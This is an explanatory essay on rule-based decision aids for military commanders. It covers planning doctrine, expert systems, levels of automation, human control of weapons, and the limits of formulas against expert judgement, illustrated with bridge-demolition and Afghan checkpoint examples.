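# Rule-based decision aids for military commanders and the division of work between machine and human judgement

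## What rule-based decision aids are and what commanders decide

A rule-based decision aid is a tool whose outputs follow from conditions and procedures that people wrote and that other people can inspect. Examples include a checklist, a decision tree for soldiers at a checkpoint, and the conditions under which an air-defence system will treat a fast, descending object as a missile. Armies used such aids on paper long before they had computers. Computerised aids belong to a wider family of software called decision-support systems, which give a person analyses, predictions or recommendations for a decision the person formally makes. Much of the newer decision-support software consists of learned models, such as neural networks, whose behaviour comes from fitting parameters to data. Whether commanders could get useful help from written rules, without handing decisions to neural networks, depends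 on how the rules work and what commanders decide.

### Commanders, staffs and the planning process

A commander is the officer who has authority over a unit and is accountable for what it does. Commanders of battalions (several hundred soldiers) and larger units have a staff of intelligence, operations, supply and artillery officers, who gather information and work out plans but do not command. Under US Army doctrine, planning is "commander driven and staff supported". Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, who served on a brigade staff, describe this division of work in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. The commander frames the problem, defines the end state, selects the decisive operation and accepts risk. The staff keeps its estimates up to date, compares options and turns the commander's guidance into orders.

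They do this work through the military decision-making process, which has seven steps. Suppose a division orders one of its brigades, a few thousand soldiers, to keep an enemy from crossing a river. When the mission arrives, the brigade staff works out how much time it has and warns the battalions below it. The next step is mission analysis. *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, splits this step into 18 sub-steps. The staff looks for stated and implied tasks in the division's order, studies the enemy, terrain, weather and civilians, and separates facts from assumptions. Meanwhile, the commander does a separate analysis, which helps in judging the staff's.

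The staff then develops courses of action, which are possible plans for the mission, stated broadly enough for a commander to compare them. Examples are holding the river bank, or letting the enemy's lead units cross and attacking them on the near side. In the analysis step, the officers war-game each option against the enemy's likely moves. They then compare the options using criteria they set during mission analysis, the commander approves one, and the staff writes the order. Time is limited, and headquarters customarily divide it using a simple rule-based aid, keeping a third for themselves and leaving two-thirds to their subordinates.

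The handbook also distinguishes conceptual planning from detailed planning. Conceptual planning means understanding the problem, setting objectives and sequencing the operation in broad terms. Detailed planning means scheduling, coordination and the technical work of moving and supplying the force. Much of detailed planning is arithmetic and looking things up, such as how long a column takes to cross a bridge or how much fuel it burns on the way, and written rules could help with that. Conceptual planning relies on judgement, which here means deciding what matters, which risks are acceptable and whether the situation fits the rule.

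Judgement in this sense is distinct from predicting what will happen. Even with an exact forecast of casualties at the river, the commander would still have to decide whether the crossing is worth them. Exact forecasts are also scarce. A report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. Software can compute where a shell will land, but no amount of data can fully establish what the enemy commander intends.

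Decisions also differ by level. *Levels of War*, a US Army course text, divides them into strategic, operational and tactical. Strategy concerns national objectives and the use of military force to attain them, such as whether to defend an ally. The operational level concerns campaigns, such as which ports to take and in what order. Tactics concerns winning battles and engagements, as in the example of the brigade at the river. The boundaries are not firm, and an analysis from the Australian Army Research Centre concludes that the operational level is useful in complex wars but largely a social construction. The level matters to someone writing rules because tactical decisions, such as assigning a gun to a target, may recur many times a day, while a government may face a given strategic decision once.

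### How a rule-based aid reaches an answer

In the 1980s programmers called a computerised rule-based aid an expert system. As *Expert system for tactical data fusion* explains, a military one holds doctrine and rules of engagement (orders stating when and how forces may use force) as a set of if-then statements. An invented example shows the mechanism. An artillery headquarters receives requests for fire, and its program contains four rules:

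- If a school, hospital or place of worship stands within 500 metres of the target, then the target is sensitive.
- If the target is sensitive, then send the request to the commander.
- If the target is not sensitive and a battery with suitable ammunition is in range, then recommend that battery.
- If the target is not sensitive and no such battery is in range, then pass the request to the air staff.

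A request comes in for a target 350 metres from a school, with a battery in range. The program compares these facts with the conditions of its rules. The rule about schools matches, so the program records a new fact, that the target is sensitive. This meets the condition of a second rule, which sends the request to the commander, and the program stops. The officer can read both rules and the distance that triggered the first. If the school were 800 metres away, the program would recommend the battery.

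The same content also fits into two questions. Is there a protected building within 500 metres? If yes, the request goes to the commander. If no, is a suitable battery in range? Researchers call this format a fast-and-frugal tree, a short sequence of yes-or-no questions, each of which can end the decision.

One weakness is that the 500-metre figure rests on somebody's judgement about risk. Another is that the program cannot detect that forty families have moved into an unlisted warehouse, so it will recommend the battery as readily as it would for an empty field. Such sharp failure in cases that a system's rules or data did not cover is called brittleness. CSET warns that learned models also tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data.

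Optimisation software would handle the artillery problem differently, by considering, say, twelve requests and five batteries together. People set a goal, such as the shortest total delay, and limits on range and ammunition. An algorithm then searches the possible assignments for the one that best meets the goal. An officer can check that the result respects every limit, but may find no single condition that explains why a particular battery got a particular target.

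The four rules take as given whether the building in the photograph is a school. A learned classifier would be better suited to answering that question. Its developers collect images that people have labelled and adjust the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels, rather than writing rules that describe what a school looks like. The model then labels new images. *Integración de la Inteligencia Artificial en la planificación*, an article on US Army planning, gives the example of a model that learns to recognise enemy equipment from a limited set of labelled satellite images and then searches a much larger unlabelled set.

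A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to generate text. The three captains' brigade used one during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation for about twenty minutes, and half an hour later the staff had a draft brigade order in the correct format. The brigade produced three full orders during the exercise in roughly 23 hours each, which the captains describe as much faster than most brigade staffs manage. When the section chiefs checked the work, they caught wrong unit names, inverted phase lines (lines on the map that coordinate movement), control measures that did not exist in the original order, and travel times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. A program that applies the four artillery rules can also be badly wrong, but it cannot invent a phase line.

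Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, credit rule-based systems with high interpretability and reliability. They describe models that learn the whole path from raw data to output as fast and scalable but harder to explain, which matters when somebody must justify a decision. They propose combining the approaches. A classifier's label "school", for instance, could trigger the first artillery rule, which would then be only as reliable as the label.

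### Who acts

"Rule-based" describes how a system produces its output, while "autonomous" describes who acts on that output. A pressure-fused landmine is both, because it applies one if-then rule and no person approves the explosion. The language model at Fort Polk was a neural network, but it was purely advisory. People often confuse the two terms because they wrongly assume that simple rules leave humans in charge and neural networks take over.

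A level of automation is how much of a task the machine does. The best-known scale comes from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who first worked on it with William Verplank in a 1970s study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory primer on air defence, reproduces a later version with ten levels. The right-hand column below applies these levels to the artillery request.

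| Level | What the computer does | The artillery request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Officers pick a battery from the map |
| 2 | Shows a complete set of options | The screen lists every battery |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists the three in range |
| 4 | Recommends one | The screen marks one battery |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if a person approves | The fire order goes out when an officer presses a key |
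| 6 | Carries it out unless a person vetoes it in a limited time | The order goes out after 30 seconds unless an officer cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The order goes out at once and a message follows |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | An officer finds out by checking the log |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its program calls for it | Officers see only the cases the program flags |
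| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the operator | The batteries fire without any officer's involvement |

The four rules could run unchanged at almost any of these levels. An officer who does nothing blocks the action at level 5 but permits it at level 6. A single number can also obscure differences within a system, which may collect information automatically but leave the choice of action to people. Sheridan later helped produce a version of the scale that rates four stages separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

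Some air defence systems can operate at more than one level of the scale. The US Army's Missile Minder, a command system of the 1970s, recommended which weapons to use against which threats, and its operators could also let it generate the commands automatically. Patriot, a missile system that the Army fielded in the early 1980s, has semi-automatic and automatic modes, so an operator can hand control to the computer by switching to automatic. Hawley and colleagues argue that such systems turn operators into supervisors, a different job in which people tend to lose track of the situation and let their skills decay. Approval can also become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or miss what it does not flag, despite contrary evidence. An officer who presses the key every time is only nominally working at level 5.

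Public debate mostly uses coarser terms. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, an attack drone from the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on each target. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it. Patriot worked this way in both Gulf wars, when it engaged ballistic missiles in automatic mode under an operator's supervision. On warships with Aegis, the US Navy's combat system, crews write some of the rules themselves as doctrine statements, which are if-then settings that they enter in advance and the machine then applies.

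A human is out of the loop when the machine selects and attacks a target without further human action. Just Security gives the example of the V2U, a drone Russia deployed in February 2025 that can reportedly find, choose and strike targets without an operator.

These phrases are not agreed legal categories, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes, and some cases fit them badly. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators concluded that operators had directed it towards the station and that its software had then picked the specific object to hit, probably propane tanks. The phrases also match American policy less closely than officials sometimes imply. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that the US requires a human in the loop. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy instead requires "appropriate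 levels of human judgment", a standard with no agreed definition. In 2026 the White House ordered a revision of the directive.

### From expert systems to language models

The idea of putting an officer's expertise into a program took hold in the early 1980s. In *Toward an Expert Aid for Tactical Air Targeting*, Callero, Gorlin and colleagues (1981) at RAND, a research organisation that works for the US military, set out to test whether an expert system could improve the choice of targets for air attack. They chose this approach over other kinds of programming because users would need to interact with the program and change it easily. The result was *TATR*, a prototype that helped targeting officers select and rank enemy airfields and the targets on each one. Callero, Waterman and Kipps (1984) described it in a report for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's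 research funder.

DARPA also began a larger effort in 1983, the Strategic Computing programme, which aimed to build machine intelligence on top of much faster computers. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes the programme's three showcase applications, one of which was to help a fleet commander plan.

Officers studying at the Army War College were the experts who supplied the rules for an Army system that planned operations at the level of a corps (tens of thousands of soldiers). *Artificial intelligence*, their 1987 study project, describes how computer scientists worked with them to extract the rules, guidelines and habits of thought they used to produce a plan. Such a program could contain only the knowledge that the officers managed to put into words.

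The stated aims were often modest. *An Initial Study Examining the Feasibility of Expert System Technology* (Albano and Gearhart, 1988), written by two US Marine Corps officers, proposed an expert system for coordinating the Corps's artillery, aircraft and other supporting fire. They wanted to automate routine, repetitive work because they expected people to do it worse as fatigue, confusion and the pace of combat increased. They said they did not want to replace Marines, and they did not claim that a program would have better tactical ideas than an officer.

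Few of the planning aids lasted. Work continued into the 2000s on programs such as CADET, which expanded a commander's outline into a detailed plan. But according to *Integración de la Inteligencia Artificial en la planificación*, the Army abandoned each of its earlier attempts to bring AI into planning because the technology could not survive on the battlefield. Written rules did much better inside weapons such as Patriot, where decisions were narrow and had to be made very quickly.

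Learned models became prominent in the 2010s, when neural networks became good at recognising objects in images, and language models followed. Park and colleagues note that by 2026 the US military had integrated Anthropic's language model Claude into its Maven Smart System, an intelligence platform, to help analyse reports and prioritise potential targets. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a planning trial at the Army's staff college that compared a conventional staff of 14 students with two students using a set of AI agents. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Army's doctrine writers, whose publications supply many of the conditions that rule-based aids apply, are learning to use generative tools in their own work.

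## Choosing which decisions to give to rules

Most command decisions have some parts that suit rules and some that don't. Suppose the brigade defending the river has one bridge in its sector, and its engineers have fixed explosives to the piers. Somebody has to collect the scouts' reports and drone pictures, work out when the enemy's lead battalion could arrive, choose whether to blow the bridge tonight or wait, and fire the charges. A program would do some of these jobs well and others badly, so it makes sense to divide the decision into its parts before choosing whether a person or a program should do each one.

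### Four stages of a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies Sheridan's scale to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In THAAD, a US Army system that intercepts ballistic missiles, the computer does much of the work in the first three stages, but a person controls the launch.

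Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) apply the model to military command in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, with THAAD as an example. They would automate gathering and analysis to a very high level if necessary, but keep selection at a moderate level unless the software is almost perfectly reliable, which they think is rare. Their main evidence is that in simulated targeting tasks, wrong recommendations damaged people's choices much more than wrong information did. On this advice, the brigade's software could map the reports and calculate arrival times, while officers decided about the bridge.

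The advice depends on officers still being able to see the raw data, which a headquarters that receives thousands of reports a day cannot guarantee. If the software discards a scout's report as a duplicate, the commander still makes the decision, but with incomplete information. Rules that filter information therefore need as much scrutiny as rules that recommend actions.

Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* offers tests for setting the level of automation at each stage. The main tests cover the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, while secondary tests cover reliability and the consequences of error. These tests help a designer who already has a workable aid, but they do not address whether anyone could write good rules for the decision.

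### Skills, rules and knowledge

Whether a decision can be given to rules depends on the kind of thinking it requires. In a 1983 paper, Jens Rasmussen, of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, described three levels at which people control complicated equipment. Skill-based behaviour is practised movement that needs little conscious attention. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored procedure, which may come from experience or from instructions such as a recipe. In knowledge-based behaviour, no known rule fits, so the person has to state the goal, think about how the system works and test possible plans, usually mentally.

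Switching from following rules to reasoning from knowledge can be hard. Rasmussen quotes the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who testified to Congress after the 1979 accident. One said he had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. Another said the crew were still trying to determine which procedure to follow, although nobody had written one for what was happening. Officers who rely on a rule-based aid could easily make the same mistake, and the aid's good record would make it more likely, because they would have little practice at working without the rule.

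The opposite mistake is to make people reason through decisions that a rule could handle. Vicente and Rasmussen, in *Ecological Interface Design*, advise designers not to force people to think at a higher level than the task demands. A supply officer who works out fuel consumption from first principles every evening has less attention left for the bridge.

In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) used the three levels to advise on what to automate. She added a fourth level, expertise, which people gain by using their knowledge in very different conditions. A pilot who has handled many system failures is more expert than one who has flown the same hours without any. In her scheme, skill-based tasks are the best candidates for automation if the sensors are reliable, and rule-based tasks are possible candidates if the rules are well established and tested. For knowledge-based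 tasks, software can organise and filter information. At the level of expertise, it can assist a person, who reasons better than the software does.

Some of this is out of date. Cummings reproduces Paul Fitts's 1951 list, which describes machines as poor at recognising patterns, and she writes that knowledge-based reasoning is beyond computers "for now". Learned models now search satellite images for enemy equipment, and the language model at Fort Polk drafted a brigade order in half an hour. A division of work based on what machines cannot do will need revising every few years.

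Her points about uncertainty have lasted better. A route planner finds the fastest road but will send a convoy into a blockage that is missing from its data. Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, similarly compares two kinds of target. A weapon can hit a fixed installation whose position is known, but before an attack on an individual, somebody or something must establish that this is the right person and that no bystander will die. The if-then rule might be equally short in both cases, but its conditions are much harder to check when the target is a person.

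### Prediction and judgement

Economists distinguish prediction from judgement more exactly, and *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) applies their distinction to military decisions. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, and judgement means specifying payoffs, or how good or bad each outcome would be.

A little arithmetic shows how the two combine at the bridge. Let *p* be the probability that the enemy reaches it tonight. Let *L* be the harm of losing the bridge intact, and *N* the harm of destroying it needlessly. Waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and blowing the bridge has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *N*. Blowing it is better when

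*p* > *N* / (*N* + *L*).

If the commander thinks losing the bridge would be four times as bad as destroying it needlessly, the threshold for destroying it is 1/5, or 20%. If the two would be equally bad, the threshold is 50%. At a forecast of 35%, a commander with the first view would therefore destroy the bridge and one with the second would wait, and a more accurate forecast would not settle their disagreement.

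Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that people can automate a decision when they can specify the judgement in advance. A commander who sets the threshold at 20% has made a judgement that a program could apply all night. But suppose that at nine o'clock two thousand refugees start walking towards the bridge from the far bank. Destroying the bridge needlessly would now be much worse, so the old threshold is wrong, and someone has to notice that the payoffs have changed because the program will keep applying the threshold it was given.

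Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military work by how good the data are and how difficult the judgements are. Logistics and administration usually have plentiful data and clear goals, so they suit automation. Strategy and command have sparse data and difficult judgements, so people have the advantage. Intelligence and planning often have plentiful data but difficult judgements, so Goldfarb and Lindsay recommend that people and machines work together. They see the greatest risk of harm from automation where the goal is clear but the data are poor, because the machine may attack the wrong target with high confidence.

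Sparse data is a problem for written rules as well as for machine learning, even though rules need no training data. If nobody has good evidence about how fast the enemy moves at night, an estimate is a guess whether a model produced it or a major wrote it into a rule, though the major's number is easier to find and dispute.

*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) argues that command requires abduction (reasoning from puzzling facts to the best explanation), whereas machine learning relies on induction from past cases. It holds that more data or computing power cannot close the gap. This is a weak basis for dividing the work, because language models now routinely propose such explanations and officers' own explanations are often wrong. The argument from payoffs is stronger because someone with authority has to decide how much the bridge is worth, however well the software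 reasons.

### How experienced commanders decide

The usual argument for leaving a choice to a commander is that the commander has experience. The psychologist Gary Klein studied how experience works by interviewing fire commanders. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1986) examined 156 decisions and found evidence of commanders comparing options in fewer than 12% of them.

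In what Klein called recognition-primed decision-making, the commander sees the situation as a familiar type, which brings to mind what to watch for, what should happen next and what usually works. The commander then imagines carrying out that action and does it if it seems to work. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it or moves on to the next idea. This is very different from the staff's comparison of courses of action.

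In one of Klein's cases, a lieutenant's crew sprayed water at what looked like a kitchen fire. The fire did not respond, and the room was too hot and too quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed because the fire was in the basement. The lieutenant had not suspected a basement fire and could not explain the order. Such knowledge is hard to write into a rule because the person who has it cannot state it.

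Recognition can also go wrong. Roth, in *The Rational Analytical Approach to Decision-Making*, compares two decisions by the captain of the American cruiser *Vincennes* in 1988. In the first, two Iranian fighters locked their targeting radar on the ship, a hostile act under the rules of engagement. The captain judged that they would not attack and held fire, and the fighters turned back. On 3 July the captain again relied on recognising a pattern, and the ship shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Roth reports Klein's view that the real cause was equipment that made the important information hard to recognise. This is a fair defence of the captain, but it means sound intuition depends on what the screens show.

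Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for research on errors of judgement, was much more sceptical of intuition than Klein. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein looked for where they disagreed and found that they largely agreed. They concluded that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right, and that intuition deserves trust when the situation contains regular cues and the person has had long practice with prompt feedback. A sergeant who has searched thousands of vehicles may meet these conditions for searches, but a general choosing where to attack in a first major war probably does not. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) makes the related point that machines need many opportunities for training, but war is rare and unpredictable.

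*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that officers develop intuition by making independent decisions, so reliance on AI aids may gradually weaken it. The paper relies heavily on the nineteenth-century theorist Carl von Clausewitz and does not measure the loss, but the concern also applies to written rules. A rule that makes a captain's decisions more accurate now could leave the army with a less capable colonel fifteen years later.

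### Formulas against experts

The best evidence for rules comes from outside the armed forces. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts with formulas at tasks such as predicting whether a prisoner would reoffend. The experts did better in at most one. In *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies from health and psychology. Formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, and the experts were substantially better in 6–16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally well, so the formula is still the better choice if it costs less.

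Many of those formulas got their weights from data, so by this standard they are simple learned models. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) connects them to rules that people write. In one of the studies it reports, people predicted graduate students' grades from ten facts about each student. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Adding up the ten facts with equal weights gave 0.60, and weights fitted to data gave 0.57 on new cases. People had trouble combining the facts consistently. For the equal-weight rule, they had to know which facts mattered and in which direction, but not exactly how much.

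Meehl also described the best-known objection. Suppose a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported American missiles, had knowledge of this kind. According to the Stanley Center, he distrusted the alarm because a real attack would involve far more than a few missiles.

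People see too many exceptions to rules. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a study in which a rule identified progressive brain dysfunction correctly in 83% of new cases, while experienced clinicians managed 58% from the same data. The clinicians improved to 75% when researchers also showed them the rule's answers, but they would have done better by always accepting the rule.

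For example, suppose a rule gives the right answer in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. An officer overrides it 20 times and catches 6 of its errors. The other 14 overrides replace right answers with wrong ones, so the number of right answers falls to 82. If all errors are equally serious, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides catch a mistake. This no longer holds if some errors are much worse than others. Petrov would have been right to doubt the alarm even if it was probably genuine, because reporting a false attack could have led to a nuclear war.

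A sensible policy would let commanders override a rule because of definite facts that others can check, such as refugees on the bridge, but discourage overrides based on a general feeling that this case is different. The drawback is that this policy would have overruled the lieutenant at the kitchen fire, who was acting on a feeling. A feeling should be enough when the safer action, such as leaving a building, does little harm and is easy to reverse.

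It is unclear how far this research applies to war. Enemies adapt to defeat a formula, which hospital patients do not usually try to do. Outcomes are also harder to check than in medicine, because nobody may ever learn whether a cancelled attack would have worked. And because the studies concern predictions, they do not justify letting a formula decide how many casualties a bridge is worth.

### Seven questions for each part

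These arguments suggest a procedure. Divide the decision into its four stages, and separate the predictions in each from the judgements. Then ask seven questions about each part:

- Does it recur often enough to repay the work of writing and testing a rule?
- Do conditions stay much the same from one case to the next?
- Does anyone find out, fairly soon, whether the answer was right?
- Have the people with authority agreed on their aims precisely enough to write them down?
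- How much time is there?
- Can anyone undo the action?
- Could an enemy gain by learning the rule and adapting to it?

The questions about recurrence, stability and feedback closely match Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition. The answers therefore indicate whether anyone is likely to decide correctly, but they are not by themselves a reason to prefer officers to rules. When a decision recurs in stable conditions with good feedback, a rule usually does better because it applies the same standard even when an officer would be tired. Without those conditions, officers may be no more accurate than the rule, but they can ask for more information, notice that the aims have changed and answer for the result, which is the case for leaving the decision to them.

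Decisions made under time pressure still need judgement, but people may have to exercise it earlier. If a crew has only ten seconds to act, the commander has to decide beforehand which risks are acceptable. The enemy's ability to adapt matters most when a rule triggers an action that gives up something valuable. An enemy who learned of the 20% threshold could stage a feint towards the bridge and trick the brigade into destroying its own crossing.

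The table applies the questions to six decisions. The main effort is the unit or attack that gets priority for support. A proportionality judgement is a judgement about whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A nuclear alert here means a warning of incoming nuclear missiles.

| Decision | Recurrence and feedback | Stability and enemy adaptation | Agreement on aims | Time and reversibility | Work for rules | Work for people |
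|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel estimate | Daily; actual use soon shows errors | Fairly stable; the enemy can cut roads | High | Hours; a reserve covers mistakes | The whole calculation | Setting the reserve |
| Vehicle at a checkpoint | Many times a day; patchy feedback | Attackers can learn the routine | Mostly set by the rules of engagement | Seconds; stopping a car is reversible, shooting is not | The order of checks and warnings | The decision to shoot |
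| Incoming missile | Rare outside war, but crews can simulate it | Physics is stable; the enemy can change its tactics | High | Seconds or minutes; a launch is irreversible | Classification, the choice of interceptor and sometimes firing | The settings, and when to allow automatic fire |
| Choice of main effort | Once or a few times per operation; late, unclear feedback | The enemy will try to exploit it | Often disputed | Hours or days; costly to change | Checks of distance, supply and available forces | The choice |
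| Proportionality judgement | Recurs, but cases differ; feedback is often missing | The enemy may move among civilians | No agreed scale | Minutes to days; deaths are irreversible | Estimates of blast, lists of protected sites, compulsory referral | Weighing harm against advantage |
| Nuclear alert | False alarms, with no real attack to learn from | Unknown | Leaders may disagree even about whether to retaliate | Minutes; a mistake could be catastrophic | Comparison of sensors; blocks on automatic launch | Interpretation and any decision to launch |

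Four of these decisions could end in killing, but they do not all need the same division of work between machine and human. A short deadline is a good reason to automate defensive fire against a conventional missile but not nuclear retaliation, even though both decisions may begin with a fast object on a screen and a few minutes to respond. Delay in firing at a conventional missile can kill the people the battery is protecting, while a mistaken shot does terrible but limited harm. Crews can also practise against simulated missiles. A mistaken nuclear launch could start the war that the weapons are meant to deter, and nobody has experience of a real attack.

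Automatic defence still requires judgement. Hawley and colleagues use Sheridan's distinction between sharing control, where the person and the computer handle different things at the same time, and trading it, where one takes over from the other. A Patriot operator who switches to automatic mode is trading control, so the important decisions are when to hand it over and when to take it back. They also attribute an unacceptable number of Patriot attacks on friendly forces, particularly in the 2003 Iraq war, to misclassified tracks. In the terms of the table, the aims were clear and the rules were fast, but the system sometimes misidentified its targets.

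The checkpoint example shows why armies should assess each part of a decision separately. An army could write a rule for when soldiers should wave a car down, because a mistake delays the driver by only a few minutes. The same evidence may be too weak to justify shooting. When a commander has to judge whether a strike is proportionate, software can estimate how many people are in the building, and a rule can prevent the strike until the commander has seen the estimate. Neither can determine how much harm to those people would be justified by destroying a weapons store, because there is no agreed way to compare the two.

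### Work that does not divide neatly

Some researchers reject this whole way of dividing work. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that automating a task changes the rest of the work by creating new tasks, such as checking the machine's inputs and working out what it is doing. The brigade's arrival-time program would relieve an officer of arithmetic, but someone would then have to check that scouts entered their reports in the right format.

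Levels of automation have attracted similar criticism. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether they predict human performance or help in designing complex systems. Sheridan himself remarked that people had taken the descriptions more seriously than expected, according to a passage on STS Roundtable. In a talk published by the National Academies, Cummings described students who hear "level five" and design the whole system to level five, although a single mission needs several levels. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the approach and argues that adjusting the model can answer part of the criticism.

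The critics would start from how people and machines depend on each other. Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that the need to work with people should influence which abilities engineers build into a machine, and that engineers cannot simply add teamwork at the end. *Coactive Design* (2014), by Johnson and colleagues, describes a practical method. For each task, designers ask who could do it, how reliably, and who could help. They then work out what each party must be able to observe about the other, predict about its behaviour and direct it to do.

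The objection is convincing about design but does not settle who has the final say. However closely an officer and a program work together on the bridge, the brigade needs to know whether the program can fire the charges. The seven questions help to decide that, and the critics' method then helps to make the arrangement work. The officer should be able to see which scout report produced the arrival time, get a warning before the forecast reaches 20%, and remove a report that looks false. Someone also needs to enter information about the refugees into the program.

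## Writing rules for a recurring tactical decision

Vehicles approach checkpoints many times a day, often enough to make a rule worth writing. In *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, Keller and Katsikopoulos wrote one for NATO soldiers in Afghanistan who had to judge whether an oncoming vehicle carried a suicide bomber. The rule is a fast-and-frugal tree with three questions, and they compared its results with what soldiers had done in 1,060 real incidents.

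The soldiers already had a laminated card with the main rules of engagement, which restricted lethal force to self-defence and use against positively identified enemies. NATO also listed steps of increasing force: shout a warning, show a weapon, fire a warning shot, fire into the grille or tyres, destroy the vehicle. Soldiers were to work through the steps "if time and circumstances permit". This guidance did not help them decide whether a car was a threat or how far to escalate.

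Oppel (2010), in *Tighter Rules Fail to Stem Deaths of Innocent Afghans at Checkpoints*, reported that troops in convoys and at checkpoints had killed 30 Afghans and wounded 80 since the previous summer, none of whom had proved dangerous. New orders to protect civilians made little difference to these shootings. According to UN figures that Keller and Katsikopoulos cite, deaths from close air support fell from 359 in 2009 to 171 in 2010, but deaths in checkpoint and convoy shootings rose from 36 to 45. Higher headquarters had to approve the air strikes, whereas a soldier at a checkpoint had to decide alone in a few seconds.

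### The rule soldiers were already using

The incident reports cover January 2004 to December 2009 and come from military records published by WikiLeaks. A suicide bomber attacked in seven of the incidents. In the other 1,053, nobody in the vehicle was hostile, and soldiers killed or injured 204 civilians.

All 1,053 reports mention whether the driver complied by slowing down, stopping or moving aside, and soldiers were in effect following a rule that depended only on this. When drivers did not comply, soldiers moved to a higher step in 1,020 incidents, repeated a step in 29 and gave up in only four. They stopped escalating every time a driver complied.

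In one report, a white Toyota Corolla with two people in it approached too fast, and the driver ignored several signals. The soldiers had intelligence about a possible bomb in a Corolla, so they opened fire. They wounded two people, one of them a child.

Compliance matters to soldiers because a car that slows down gives them more time, but it is weak evidence of the driver's intent. A speeding driver may be a bomber or, in an example from Just Security, a man rushing his pregnant wife to hospital. General Stanley McChrystal, the NATO commander, told troops that drivers might not know how to respond to a signal and might panic at a warning shot, according to a transcript in Talking Points Memo's *Gen. McChrystal*. The one-question rule was also a poor defence, since it stopped none of the seven bombers.

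### Choosing and ordering the questions

Keller and Katsikopoulos looked for better questions by reading the professional literature, watching training, and interviewing German army instructors and soldiers with combat experience. They had planned to study only checkpoints but found that convoys and foot patrols faced the same problem with vehicles. They left out people approaching on foot, who give different signs and move at a different speed.

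*Tying up loose ends* (Keller, Czienskowski and Feufel, 2014) describes the interviews and lists the six possible signs of an attacker that the search produced: a single occupant, high speed, a match with an intelligence report, visible weapons, incoming fire, and a car sitting low as if heavily loaded. The instructors advised using no more than three, because soldiers might have only seconds to decide. The researchers therefore combined the signs that were rare or hard to see into one question about other threat information. This made the tree shorter but less reliable, since two soldiers could look at the same car and answer differently.

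The tree that Keller and Katsikopoulos tested works like this:

1. Does the vehicle have more than one occupant? If yes, treat it as non-hostile. If no, go on.
2. Is the driver complying? If no, treat the vehicle as hostile. If yes, go on.
3. Is there any other sign of a threat? If yes, treat the vehicle as hostile. If no, treat it as non-hostile.

The experts agreed that the number of occupants was by far the best clue. A suicide bomber is valuable to an insurgent group, so putting two in one car would be a waste. A passenger therefore suggests that the car is harmless, but many harmless people also drive alone. Asking about occupants first saves time because most Afghan cars carry several people, and the tree needed only this question for 84% of the harmless vehicles.

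Compliance comes next because soldiers care about it and need traffic to stop anyway. The last question is meant to catch a bomber who obeys signals in order to get close.

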